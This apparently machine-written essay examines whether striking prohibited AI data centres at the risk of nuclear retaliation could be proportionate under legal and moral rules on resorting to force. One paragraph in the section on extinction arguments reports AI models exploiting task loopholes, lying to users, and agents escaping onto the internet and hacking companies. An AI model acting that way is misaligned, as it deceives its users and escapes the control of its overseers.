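# Weighing Nuclear-War Risk Against AI Extinction Risk Under Jus ad Bellum Proportionality

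## The 2023 call to accept a risk of nuclear war

*Jus ad bellum* is the set of legal and moral rules on when a state may resort to force. One of them, proportionality, requires that the harm done by a use of force not be excessive relative to what it achieves. Governments and philosophers usually apply this rule to wars whose stakes they can roughly picture, such as the recovery of seized territory. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made a proposal with far larger and less certain stakes. He argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and that states should therefore be ready to bomb data centres where others were building it, even in a country that might respond with nuclear weapons. Whether such a policy could be proportionate depends on how one weighs the risk of nuclear war against the risk of human extinction.

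### The rules on resorting to force

Lawyers separate *jus ad bellum*, the law on resorting to force, from *jus in bello*, the law on how parties conduct hostilities during an armed conflict. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* traces *jus ad bellum* largely to the Charter of the United Nations, which generally bans force between states, with two exceptions. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critique of American strikes on Iran, lists these as authorisation by the UN Security Council and self-defence in response to an armed attack, under Article 51 of the Charter. A state that pleads self-defence must also meet the customary-law conditions of necessity, which requires that no reasonable alternative to force would achieve the legitimate aim, and proportionality.

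The moral form of jus ad bellum is older than the UN Charter and belongs to the just war tradition in philosophy. Its first condition is a just cause, meaning a wrong grave enough to make war a fitting response. It also requires necessity and proportionality, and most writers add further conditions, such as a reasonable prospect of success. The moral and legal forms can lead to different conclusions about the same war. Many philosophers think a government that massacres its own citizens may give outsiders a just cause, but a lawyer would still ask for a Security Council resolution.

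On the ordinary reading of Article 51, an AI project is not an armed attack, because a company that trains a model uses no force against anyone. The danger lies in what the system might do later. Bombing the project would therefore be preventive force, which is used against a danger that is not yet imminent, and most international lawyers regard that as unlawful. The rest of this discussion assumes, for the sake of argument, that a government has a lawful ground for using force and that force is necessary, because the government would still have to show that the force was proportionate.

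### Why some researchers expect extinction

The argument that AI could end humanity comes in large part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), machines can surpass human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The paper argues that a system far better than people at everything, which researchers call artificial superintelligence, would very likely pursue goals, because doing long and difficult tasks well is largely a matter of pursuing goals. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and this would make the superintelligence lethal.

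The argument depends most on its third step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An automated training process, rather than an engineer writing code, sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights in a modern AI system. Nobody can tell from these weights why the system made a given choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. A system that developed aims of its own in training might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of putting the planet to some other use. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky adds that there would be no second attempt after this one because everyone would be dead.

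Some of this is already visible on a small scale. Scher and colleagues point to models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, in July 2026, hacked other companies. (So8res is the user name of Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky.) Such incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control what they build, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would want everyone dead or would manage to kill them. Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the argument as open, and plenty of AI researchers would agree.

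Even people who find the argument persuasive differ widely in how confident they are in it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the death of everyone was "the obvious thing that would happen". Scher and colleagues, who work at his institute, base their policy case on a lower number. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and they think this is enough to justify a worldwide halt. Both estimates are of the total risk, but a judgement of proportionality should credit force only with the risk reduction, meaning the fall in the probability of AI extinction that the use of force itself brings about. That reduction may be a small part of the total.

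### The article in TIME and its clarification

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter whose signatories wanted AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, now lists the piece as *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

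He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, member states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

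The nuclear passage follows directly and calls on diplomats to make two points explicit. The first is that preventing AI extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and the second is that allied nuclear powers will run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. The first point ranks two outcomes, while the second accepts some probability of nuclear war. A reader could agree that extinction is worse than a war that some people would survive and still reject a policy that made nuclear war likely and reduced the chance of extinction only slightly.

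The article drew attention well outside the field. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, who discussed it under its original headline, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing. One of them took its call for strikes on nuclear powers as a reason to distrust the kind of utilitarian reasoning that leads to such conclusions. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop. The headline is a defensible summary of his ranking of the two risks, but the report of a nuclear threat is wrong. He replied to such readings on Twitter on 31 March.

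In his clarification, the attacking states use only conventional weapons, and the nuclear danger is that the state they attack might retaliate with nuclear weapons or threaten to. He wrote that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons "continues to make sense to me" and saw no reason to give it up. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance announcing strikes on non-signatories would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq as a precedent. He called the proposal a last resort and did not expect anyone to adopt it. This report calls the clarified proposal the strike policy, meaning a declared readiness to destroy a prohibited AI data centre by conventional attack, even in a nuclear-armed state.

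Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in the same clarification. He wrote that if Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs carried some risk of annihilating humanity, they would not think it in their interest to let Russia build a large GPU cluster, even if Russia were certain to respond to the cluster's destruction with nuclear weapons.

The Russian example goes beyond accepting "some risk". In the article, Yudkowsky accepts a possible nuclear war to prevent an extinction he considers almost certain if the work goes on. In the Russian example, nuclear retaliation is certain, and the allies need only believe that extinction is possible. A person could find the first trade reasonable and the second monstrous. How bad the second would be depends a good deal on the scale of the retaliation, which he doesn't specify. Retaliation "with nuclear weapons" could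 mean one warhead on a military base or the whole arsenal.

Yudkowsky's example is about deterrence. He thought that vagueness about what would make states fight had started both world wars, and he wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance so that Russia would not build in the belief that they would back down. He added that this advice would hold even if the danger from AI were unreal, so long as the allies believed in it. That is probably right as advice about signalling, but it means the example only illustrates what a convinced coalition would do and cannot show that the strike is justified. The deterrent purpose also makes the added nuclear risk, meaning the rise in the probability of nuclear war that the strike policy causes, smaller than the chance of retaliation after a strike, because no strike is needed if the threat works.

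Yudkowsky did not claim much credit for this. In a note of 30 March he had written that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, though he granted that George Orwell, who cared about the count of actual dead bodies, had a point. Orwell's count is the one that matters for proportionality. Yudkowsky also defended lawful force in the note as different in kind from private violence. He said he had been frank about the downsides of his proposal partly so that honest opponents could argue that they were not worth accepting, as someone objecting on grounds of proportionality would.

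### Bostrom's earlier case for striking first

The idea goes back at least to "Existential Risks" (2002), the paper that gave the study of human extinction much of its vocabulary. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that states should stay ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. In his nanotechnology example, a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom, and it has become clear that destructive self-copying devices will be far easier to make than any defence against them. Most countries accept controls, but one refuses. Bostrom argued that the others should try diplomacy first and then force. He held that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the normal respect for sovereignty, and that the refusing state's decision to go ahead should itself count as aggression because it endangers the rest of the world more than firing several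 nuclear missiles in random directions would.

That last move is an attempt to meet the armed-attack requirement by redefinition, and few international lawyers would accept it. Bostrom was more conventional on proportionality. He held that the intervention should be no greater than the aim requires, and that compensation for the people of the target country might be appropriate. But his example is an easier case than Yudkowsky's, because he stipulates that inaction would very likely lead to catastrophe and does not include nuclear retaliation by the target. The argument from sovereignty settles very little when the probability of catastrophe is disputed and the target has a nuclear arsenal.

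### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the policy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published on 16 September 2025. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They hold that states must be prepared to bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, because data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* replied that the scheme might well start that war and destroy humanity before AI could. Transformer's *Book Review* objected to the presentation, arguing that the book gained nothing by talking about bombs because threats of force stand behind all international agreements. Force does stand behind many treaties, but usually not against a nuclear power that never signed.

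Yudkowsky and colleagues recall in their anniversary post that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. This was a sign of attention but far from official support for airstrikes.

The fullest version of the policy is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for these measures does not exist, and they propose to build up to them in stages.

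Article XII, which is also on the book's website, covers enforcement. It invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that, given the scale and speed of the threat, self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. Any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military attack on the hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council come first. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a regime.

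Much of this is more careful than the TIME article. But Article XII does not address a target with nuclear weapons, the problem that made the TIME article notorious. The parties promise one another not to treat Protective Actions as provocations or take reprisals for them, but a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty has made no such promise. In a footnote, the draft calls the creation of a single superintelligence "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", whereas Yudkowsky had ranked it as worse. If the two were only comparable, a strike that was sure to start such an exchange could hardly be worth making. The footnote may just be loosely worded, since the draft's preamble describes superintelligence killing all people.

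The trigger for force matters as well. Under the draft's definitions, the parties must assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. But developers have already exceeded the limit for training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the permitted maximum. A party could therefore bomb a training run smaller than some that have already finished without causing a catastrophe. The drafters set the limit this low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Still, the lower the limit, the less stopping any one violator reduces the risk, while the risk of retaliation stays the same.

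The draft requires that Protective Actions be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". Read literally, this limits force to what is needed to stop the project and does not count the deaths that might follow from retaliation. The coalition's Executive Council would review each action afterwards and could find it disproportionate. But the Council decides by consensus and its founding members are the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft gives the Council no standard for how much harm would be too much.

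## What the legal rule of proportionality measures

The draft treaty lacks a standard of excessive harm, and international law does not clearly supply one. The UN Charter never mentions proportionality. *Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) traces the requirement to decisions of the International Court of Justice and to the practice of states. Almost all lawyers accept the requirement, but they disagree over what a state has to compare with what. On one widely held view, the comparison leaves out the risk of nuclear war entirely.

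### Three tests under one name

Kretzmer (2013), in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, distinguished three tests that lawyers had often confused. Under the "tit for tat" test, the defender's force must roughly match the attack it suffered. A state that lost a patrol boat could sink a patrol boat, but not a fleet. Under the "means-end" test, which lawyers now often call functional proportionality, the size of the attack doesn't matter in itself, and the defender may use whatever force it needs for a legitimate end, such as driving out an invader. Under the third test, "narrow proportionality", force is disproportionate if the harm it does outweighs the benefit to the state using it. Kretzmer thought lawyers had neglected this test because they assumed it mattered only for the conduct of hostilities.

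Kreß (2026) calls this weighing of harms "quantitative proportionality" in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, a study of the legality of Israel's war in Gaza. This name is clearer than the older one, which can also be confused with terms from moral philosophy. Philosophers of war use "narrow proportionality" for harm to people who have made themselves liable to some harm, and "wide proportionality" for harm to everyone else.

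Lubell and Cohen use a traffic violation to explain the difference between the functional and quantitative tests. Suppose a police officer cannot identify a driver, cannot catch up, and can stop the car only by shooting. Stopping people who break the law is a legitimate aim, and shooting is necessary to achieve it here, but it is still grossly disproportionate. The shooting would nonetheless pass a purely functional test, because the officer used no more force than the aim required.

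Few people defend the view that force used in self-defence must match the scale of the attack. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) rejects a pure "equivalence of scale". Equivalence makes sense for reprisals, which respond to a past wrong, but self-defence is meant to stop an attack, not to punish it. Kretzmer did accept a small role for the test when the original attack was limited. That seems sensible, since after a single exchange of fire at a border there may be no attack left to repel, and the response can then be measured only against the size of the incident.

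Kretzmer also observed that most disputes over proportionality are about ends. Lawyers agree that a state under attack may halt and repel the attack, but disagree about whether it may also prevent the next one or deter the enemy from trying again. The International Law Association accepts force against the expected continuation of an attack, but not an all-out war to destroy the enemy. A functional limit allows more force when the end it serves requires more. A coalition might need to destroy only a single building to stop one AI training run, but it might need to destroy every chip factory or occupy the country to ensure that nobody there ever trained such a system again.

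### The case against weighing harm

The most influential opponent of the quantitative test was Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility to the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that codifies international law. In a 1980 passage quoted by Kreß, Ago wrote that the action needed to halt an attack may have to be far larger than the attack, and that it should be judged by the result the defender has to achieve. He concluded that necessity and proportionality are "two sides of the same coin".

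Ago presented this report to his colleagues that June. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980), he told them that the law could not restrict the victim of an attack in any way that might endanger the success of its response. Willem Riphagen went further and said that the question of proportionality did not arise in self-defence against an armed attack, because aggressors had often suffered more than they meant to inflict. Stephen Schwebel endorsed Ago's treatment of the point. Ago still accepted some limit of scale, saying that self-defence could not justify a genuine act of aggression in answer to an armed attack "of limited proportions".

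A serious reason for his view is that a quantitative limit might require a state to stop fighting before it had stopped the attack, and Kreß doubts that any government would lightly accept this. The limit could also help an aggressor that hid its forces among its own civilians, because resistance would then harm more people, perhaps enough to make it unlawful.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, agrees with Ago in the Lieber Institute essay *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, which discusses the various meanings of proportionality. He holds that civilian harm has "no direct bearing" on proportionality in self-defence, because the law on the conduct of hostilities already deals with it. Harm matters only when the defender chooses between ways of stopping the attack. If a cyber operation would work as well as a missile and do less damage, the defender must use the cyber operation.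 But the defender only has to consider feasible options, may take the danger to its own forces into account, and has wide discretion in judging what is feasible.

Lubell and Cohen have a good answer to the claim that another body of law deals with civilian harm. The law on hostilities applies to one attack at a time. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect civilian losses that are excessive relative to its military advantage, but they need not add up the losses across attacks. Schmitt himself says the law provides no basis for such a total. If he is right about both rules, a war can comply with both without anyone having to ask whether it was worth the total harm it did to people.

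### The case for weighing it

According to the International Law Association's committee, proportionality is separate from necessity and requires balancing the harmful effects of defensive force against the achievement of its legitimate aims. The committee added that many supposed arguments about proportionality were really about necessity, since the critics were only saying that a state had used more force than it needed.

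The report carries weight as the view of a large group of specialists, but it does not make law, and it cautions that not every member endorses every formulation. Kreß, who sat on the committee, still considers it uncertain whether current law includes a quantitative test. Noam Lubell, the committee's rapporteur, proposed with Cohen two years later that the overall harm of a war must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. They described this principle as "at least" *lex ferenda*, meaning law as it ought to be. Their principle is broader than the committee's because it covers civil wars and binds both sides until the fighting ends. Even so, Lubell would hardly have needed that caution if the balancing of harms were settled law.

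Lubell and Cohen argue that they are restoring an old rule. Early writers such as Hugo Grotius and Francisco Suárez held that the evil of a war must not exceed the good it achieves. The rule faded after the Napoleonic wars, when states began to commit all their resources to war and lawyers turned to limiting how armies fought. For modern evidence, Lubell and Cohen cite wars that governments ended without winning, such as the American war in Vietnam and Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. This evidence is weak because governments often give up a war when it does them too much harm, which does not show that they believe the law obliges them to stop.

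States' statements about Gaza are more useful because they used legal language. At the end of October 2023, Norway's prime minister said Israel's campaign had gone "beyond proportionality" and pointed to the catastrophic consequences for civilians. In January 2024, Ireland told the Security Council that Israel was exceeding the limits of necessary and proportionate self-defence, citing the death toll, the destruction of homes and the displacement of up to two million people. In May 2025, Britain, France and Canada called the latest operations "wholly disproportionate" while reaffirming Israel's right to defend its people.

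These statements can be read either way. A government that cites a death toll may mean that the deaths outweigh the security gained, which is a quantitative judgement, or that so many deaths could not all have been needed to defeat Hamas, which is a functional one. Kreß thinks it remains open whether such practice is consistent enough to have changed the law. All three statements also concerned destruction that had already happened, so they offer little guidance on the risk of a future catastrophe.

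Kreß does not decide whether the quantitative test applies to every war of self-defence, though he finds a strong argument for it in the position of civilians, who usually bear no moral responsibility for their government's decision to attack. He does think the test applies when a state fights an armed group on the territory of a host state that is unable to stop the group. Such a host has done nothing wrongful, and most recent practice concerns cases of this kind. The defender's position also resembles a plea of necessity, which excuses a state's breach of its obligations in an emergency and already requires weighing interests.

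### How much harm is too much

Lawyers who accept a quantitative test disagree about where to set the limit. The International Law Association's wording requires the achievement of the aim to outweigh the harm, so a defensive operation that will prevent a thousand deaths would become unlawful if it caused around a thousand. This is a rough illustration, because the association's committee did not reduce harm to a death count.

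Other writers allow the defender considerably more. On one view that Kreß reports, force is disproportionate only if its harm "greatly outweighs" the harm expected if the attack continued unabated, so an operation that killed somewhat more than a thousand people could still be lawful. For host states unable to stop attacks from their territory, Kreß himself adopts what the American scholar Jens Ohlin calls "soft proportionality", under which the damage done must not substantially outweigh the damage suffered and expected. He counts both the harm the attack has already caused and the harm still to come. Some philosophers object to counting past harm because force cannot undo past deaths. Nobody has said how large an imbalance is "great" or "substantial", or which of the two words permits more.

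The strictest version comes from a diplomatic note that Mexico's envoy, Manuel Eduardo de Gorostiza, sent to the United States on 15 October 1836 after a border incident. Gorostiza accepted that a state has a duty to defend itself, but he argued that it may injure a third party in doing so only if the danger is imminent, it has no other way out, and the injury it fears is "infinitely greater than that which we are about to occasion". If "infinitely" is read as diplomatic emphasis, this standard might allow an operation that kills a handful of people to save a thousand, but certainly not one that kills nine hundred.

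Kreß considers this too strict for an unable host, which must put up with some intrusion because the danger comes from its own territory. He finds a similarly demanding standard appropriate where the injured state is a mere bystander. A state that pleads necessity against a bystander must show that the interest it protects outweighs all other considerations. He thinks the plea cannot excuse force that the UN Charter forbids, so for a military attack it can serve only as a model for how much a bystander should have to bear.

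### A strike on a data centre

Whether the strike policy's nuclear danger is legally relevant depends on which of these tests applies. Suppose a coalition fires conventional missiles at a prohibited data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The night attack kills twenty guards and technicians and ends the training run. The coalition's analysts had warned that the country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Assume, as before, that the coalition has a lawful ground for using force and no peaceful alternative.

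Requiring the coalition's response to equal the harm gives no usable answer in this case. The AI project has not yet hurt anyone, so if the coalition may return only the harm it has suffered, even a single missile is too much. If it may match the harm it fears, which is the death of everyone, almost any response would be allowed, including a nuclear attack on the host country.

The strike does well under the functional test. Ago allowed that force may be used to prevent an attack, if the law recognises preventive self-defence at all. The coalition destroyed one building and then stopped. It would have failed the test if it had also needlessly bombed the host's power stations, or had passed over a cyber operation that would have worked. It would also have failed if it had continued after the danger was gone. Kreß argues on this ground that Israel's campaign had to be judged afresh after the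 ceasefire of January 2025, and that the resumption of fighting that March was disproportionate if Israel had abandoned the truce before Hamas had breached it.

The choice of target could still pose a legal problem. Green and Waters (2015), in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions*, argue that necessity and proportionality confine self-defence to military targets, as the law on hostilities also does. A company's data centre is ordinarily a civilian building. The coalition would have to show that the work inside made it a military target, and a plan to train a dangerous system for commercial use may not be enough. This would be easier to show for a laboratory run by the host's armed forces.

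If the coalition wins that argument, the chance of nuclear retaliation does not affect the functional result. Whether that chance was one in a thousand or one in two, the missiles were needed to stop the training run, and no smaller force would have stopped it. The law on hostilities does not obviously fill the gap either, because commanders look at the incidental civilian harm of the particular attack, and this one killed twenty people.

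Under Schmitt's rule about choosing the least harmful option, nuclear risk could matter in one narrow case. If sabotage and bombing would both stop the run, and bombing were much more likely to provoke a nuclear response, a lawyer could argue that the coalition had to choose sabotage. The lawyer would have to treat the enemy's response as part of the harm done by the bombs, which the Lieber Institute essay does not discuss. The argument also depends on comparing ways of stopping the run, so it fails when bombing is the only one that will work.

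The functional test sets no upper limit on force either. If the host had buried its chips too deep for conventional weapons, and a nuclear warhead were the smallest weapon that could reach them, the test alone would not rule out the warhead. Other rules might well do so, and Yudkowsky has said that he does not want first use of nuclear weapons. But a government that relied on functional proportionality could not give the people the warhead would kill as its reason for holding back. The draft treaty's limit on Protective Actions has the same weakness if read literally.

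Only the quantitative test requires the coalition to show that the harm its strike is designed to prevent justifies the harm the strike would cause. If the strike would cause twenty deaths, the comparison is easy for anyone who takes the danger of extinction seriously. If the harm includes the danger of nuclear war, the two harms may be much closer in size, and the choice of threshold matters. Soft proportionality would let the coalition go ahead even if it judged the nuclear danger somewhat graver than the danger from AI. The Mexican standard would allow the strike only if the danger from AI were overwhelmingly greater.

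The threshold that applies would depend partly on the host's role. A government building the system itself would be in a position like an attacker's and could expect the least protection. A government that had tried and failed to shut down a private laboratory would be closer to Kreß's unable host. These are analogies, since Kreß did not write with AI in mind, but he uses the host's responsibility to decide how much intrusion a state must tolerate.

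In discussing Gaza, he also considered the other side of the balance, the harm a war would prevent. He estimated what Israel faced without the war from the damage Hamas had done in earlier years. One figure he cites, with some caution about its source, is 27 Israeli civilians killed in four short wars between 2008 and 2021. He also assumed that after the October attack Israel would have taken sensible precautions, such as moving troops back to the border, even if it had not invaded. By the same reasoning, the coalition could credit its strike only with averting the part of the danger from AI that other precautions would have left in place. It would have no earlier wars from which to estimate that part.

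### Retaliation and people in other countries

Kreß describes the harm to be weighed as the damage that the use of force "involves", and elsewhere as the damage it causes. The International Law Association refers to the "harmful effects" of the force. Both descriptions could cover harm from an enemy's predictable response. Kretzmer refers more narrowly to "the actual damage caused by the means used" (quoted by Lubell and Cohen), and a warhead launched by the host is not a means used by the coalition. These differences deserve little weight, because none of the phrases comes from a discussion of nuclear retaliation, and the authors probably did not choose their words to settle whether harm from retaliation counts.

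Kreß's accounting for Gaza comes closest to a rule on retaliation. On Israel's side of the balance, he counts all the damage Israel suffered, including its losses in the fighting, as long as its own force was lawful. By the same method, if the host of the data centre destroyed one of the coalition's cities, the dead would count among the coalition's injuries and help to justify the strike. That is reasonable when the enemy began the war and would have gone on killing anyway, but it makes no sense when the city would have survived had the coalition not struck.

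Another part of the same analysis supports putting those deaths on the opposite side. Kreß adds the threat from Hezbollah and the Houthis to the harm Israel could expect from Hamas, because Hamas meant its attack to encourage theirs. He doesn't require a joint command, and for Hezbollah it is enough that the attacks followed as a "proximate consequence". If a defender may count the attacks that its enemy's violence sets off, it should in fairness have to count those set off by its own. Kreß does not draw this conclusion, and a critic could reply that Hamas wanted Hezbollah to join in, whereas the coalition would hope that the host did nothing. Intention may well matter for blame, but a proportionality test meant to protect civilians has to be based on the harm they suffer.

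A lawyer who wanted to exclude the risk of retaliation from the proportionality assessment could cite Kreß's discussion of necessity. Some critics argue that Israel's earlier campaigns fuelled hatred and so made later attacks more likely. Kreß replies that this is "too speculative" for the law to take into account, and that necessity concerns the immediate threat, not the wider future. The second reply does not apply to nuclear retaliation, which could come within hours of a missile strike. The first is stronger, because nobody can confidently predict how a nuclear-armed government would react, and the International Court of Justice has declined to quantify nuclear risks. But the danger from AI is at least as speculative, so a coalition that excluded the nuclear risk on this ground would have trouble explaining why the AI risk should count as a reason to strike.

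A nuclear exchange would also harm people in countries outside the conflict, through fallout and the collapse of trade. Lubell and Cohen note that lawyers who consider only necessity, and only at the start of a war, will probably miss this kind of harm. They cite the refugees who fled from eastern Congo into Rwanda and from Syria into Jordan, and they credit the scholar Judith Gardam with an influential argument for counting effects on third states. Under their own principle, which they present as law still being formed, a state that wants to pursue an armed group into another country must weigh the consequences of drawing that country into the fighting. A coalition that risked widening a conflict to include nuclear powers would presumably have to do the same.

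Older authority supports the same view but does not settle the matter. Riphagen reminded the International Law Commission that even a state acting in self-defence must in principle respect the neutrality of third states. He was objecting to a draft article that could be read as excusing the defender towards the whole world, and he did not say how to weigh harm that spreads across a border. Gorostiza's note fits this situation better than the one he wrote it for, because people downwind of someone else's nuclear war are plainly third parties and have the strongest claim to the strictest standard.

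Yet these bystanders would also die if the coalition did nothing and the AI system killed everyone. In an ordinary war, a neutral population can only lose from the fighting next door, which is a good reason to require a strong justification for putting it at risk. Here, the strike could lead to a nuclear war that kills a farmer in Brazil, but it could also save him from extinction. Read literally, Kretzmer's formula would leave out that benefit, because it weighs the harm against the benefit "to the state using that force". It would be arbitrary to count only the farmer's death in a nuclear war or only his rescue from extinction. The law does not directly say whether to count both, or whether a government must answer for deaths its enemy chooses to inflict. Moral philosophers have examined the latter question much more closely.

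## Which harms and benefits count morally

Philosophers of war weigh a war's good and bad effects against each other, but they leave some effects out and give others less than full weight, depending on who is affected and how the effects come about. These rules determine how much responsibility a coalition that bombed a data centre would bear for a nuclear war that followed, and how much credit it could claim for preventing extinction.

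### What goes on each side of the balance

Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) applies different rules to benefits and harms. Hurka argues that a war's benefits count only if they belong to its just causes. The Second World War ended the Depression, but no government could justify killing people by pointing to the jobs a war would create, the scientific progress it would speed up, or the pleasure it would give soldiers who are tired of training and want to fight. Hurka sets no such limit on harms, so damage to the economy or delays to research count against a war.

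Some just causes cannot justify a war on their own but still count in its favour when another cause does. Resisting an invasion is enough to justify going to war. Disarming the invader or deterring other states is not, but those benefits also count once there is an invasion to resist. Hurka thinks most people would have rejected a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. Once the Taliban had harboured terrorists who attacked the United States, however, the improvement in women's lives helped to make the war proportionate.

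On this view, the coalition could count as a benefit the lives its strike would save from a lethal AI system, but not the commercial lead its own companies would gain from a rival's loss. It would have to count as harms the damage to any business or hospital that used the same servers and the loss of any medicines the project might have discovered.

Those medicines might save a great many people, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense* (2013–14), gives a reason to count losing them at less than full weight. He imagines an attack on ten enemy soldiers who are also surgeons and would each have saved a civilian the next day. The ten civilians then die, but the attackers have only prevented others from saving them, which McMahan considers less serious than killing ten civilians with the bombs. Patients who would have lived if the AI project had continued are in the same position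 as the surgeons' patients.

Hurka also holds that any plausible test must account for probability. A war with little chance of achieving its aims is disproportionate because its expected harm is too great for its expected good. If the coalition destroyed one data centre while three others carried on the same work elsewhere, it would have done little to save anyone.

Hurka treats an enemy's future ability to attack as a reason that can add to an existing just cause but cannot supply one. He observes that on this view Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, which Yudkowsky cited as a precedent, was wrong. A strict follower of Hurka might therefore reject the strike policy for want of a just cause, without considering proportionality.

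### People who are liable to harm and people who are not

In McMahan's account of narrow and wide proportionality, a person is liable to harm if he has forfeited his right against it, usually because he is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone else. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to him. For example, a defender may not kill a man to stop him from pinching her, even if nothing else would stop him.

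Wide proportionality covers harm to people who have not forfeited their right not to be harmed. A defender may harm them only as the lesser evil, and the harm he prevents must be substantially greater. McMahan thinks it would be disproportionate to save twenty civilians by an attack that killed ten others as a side effect, because killing people is worse than failing to save them. The standard is stricter when the deaths are the means of saving others. He supposes that one may kill at most five innocent people as a side effect of saving a hundred. It might then be wrong to kill five as a means of saving even three hundred, though not as a means of saving ten thousand. He admits that these numbers are artificially precise.

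The twenty guards and technicians who died in the imagined night strike may not have been equally responsible for the danger. An engineer who had read the warnings and carried on would bear some responsibility, while a guard who believed the building hosted a shopping website would bear hardly any. On McMahan's view, a person need not be wicked to be liable to be killed. He thinks a driver distracted by her phone is liable if nothing else will save the pedestrian in front of her.

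The Oxford philosopher David Rodin sets a stricter condition in Gildea's interview *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026). He thinks that even someone who is almost certain to attack is not liable until he has taken a wrongful step towards the attack. If a man has pulled the lever of a machine that will kill you in a year, you may act now. But you may not shoot a violently jealous husband who is looking through papers and is about to find a letter revealing your affair with his wife, however sure you are that he will then attack you. A training run already under way resembles the machine case, except that the engineers do not mean to kill anyone. A data centre that does not yet have its chips is closer to the husband case.

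This dispute matters less for the strike than it would for an ordinary war. Even if none of the twenty were liable, their deaths could be a lesser evil than extinction, provided the strike had a real chance of preventing it. The victims of a nuclear war would mostly be civilians with little or no responsibility for the AI project, so the risk of nuclear war must satisfy wide proportionality.

### Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968

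The Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led an invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Hurka thinks the invasion of Czechoslovakia gave NATO a just cause for war, but adds that most people believe a military defence of the country would have been "horribly wrong because it risked starting a global nuclear war". The usual judgement about Hungary is the same. Current Affairs' *U.S. Deliberation During Hungary's 1956 Uprising Offers Lessons on Restraint* (2022) recounts that fears of escalation, possibly to nuclear war, were central to the Eisenhower administration's response. This shows that decision-makers at the time, and not only later philosophers, took the risk seriously, though it does not prove that intervention would have been disproportionate.

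The cases of Hungary and Czechoslovakia are good evidence that the risk of escalation can make intervention wrong even when there is a just cause. Few people doubt that both were victims of aggression. Those who oppose intervention usually object to the risk of nuclear war, without claiming that such a war was certain or even likely. They also don't accept that NATO could have ignored the risk on the grounds that the Soviet Union would have been to blame for the war.

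But NATO would have been fighting for the self-government of two countries, not for the survival of humanity. Self-government is worth a great deal, and Hurka argues that a nation may kill to defend it, but its loss, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, examines fifty states that had ceased to exist and finds that thirty exist again today. Hungary and Czechoslovakia both escaped Soviet control in 1989.

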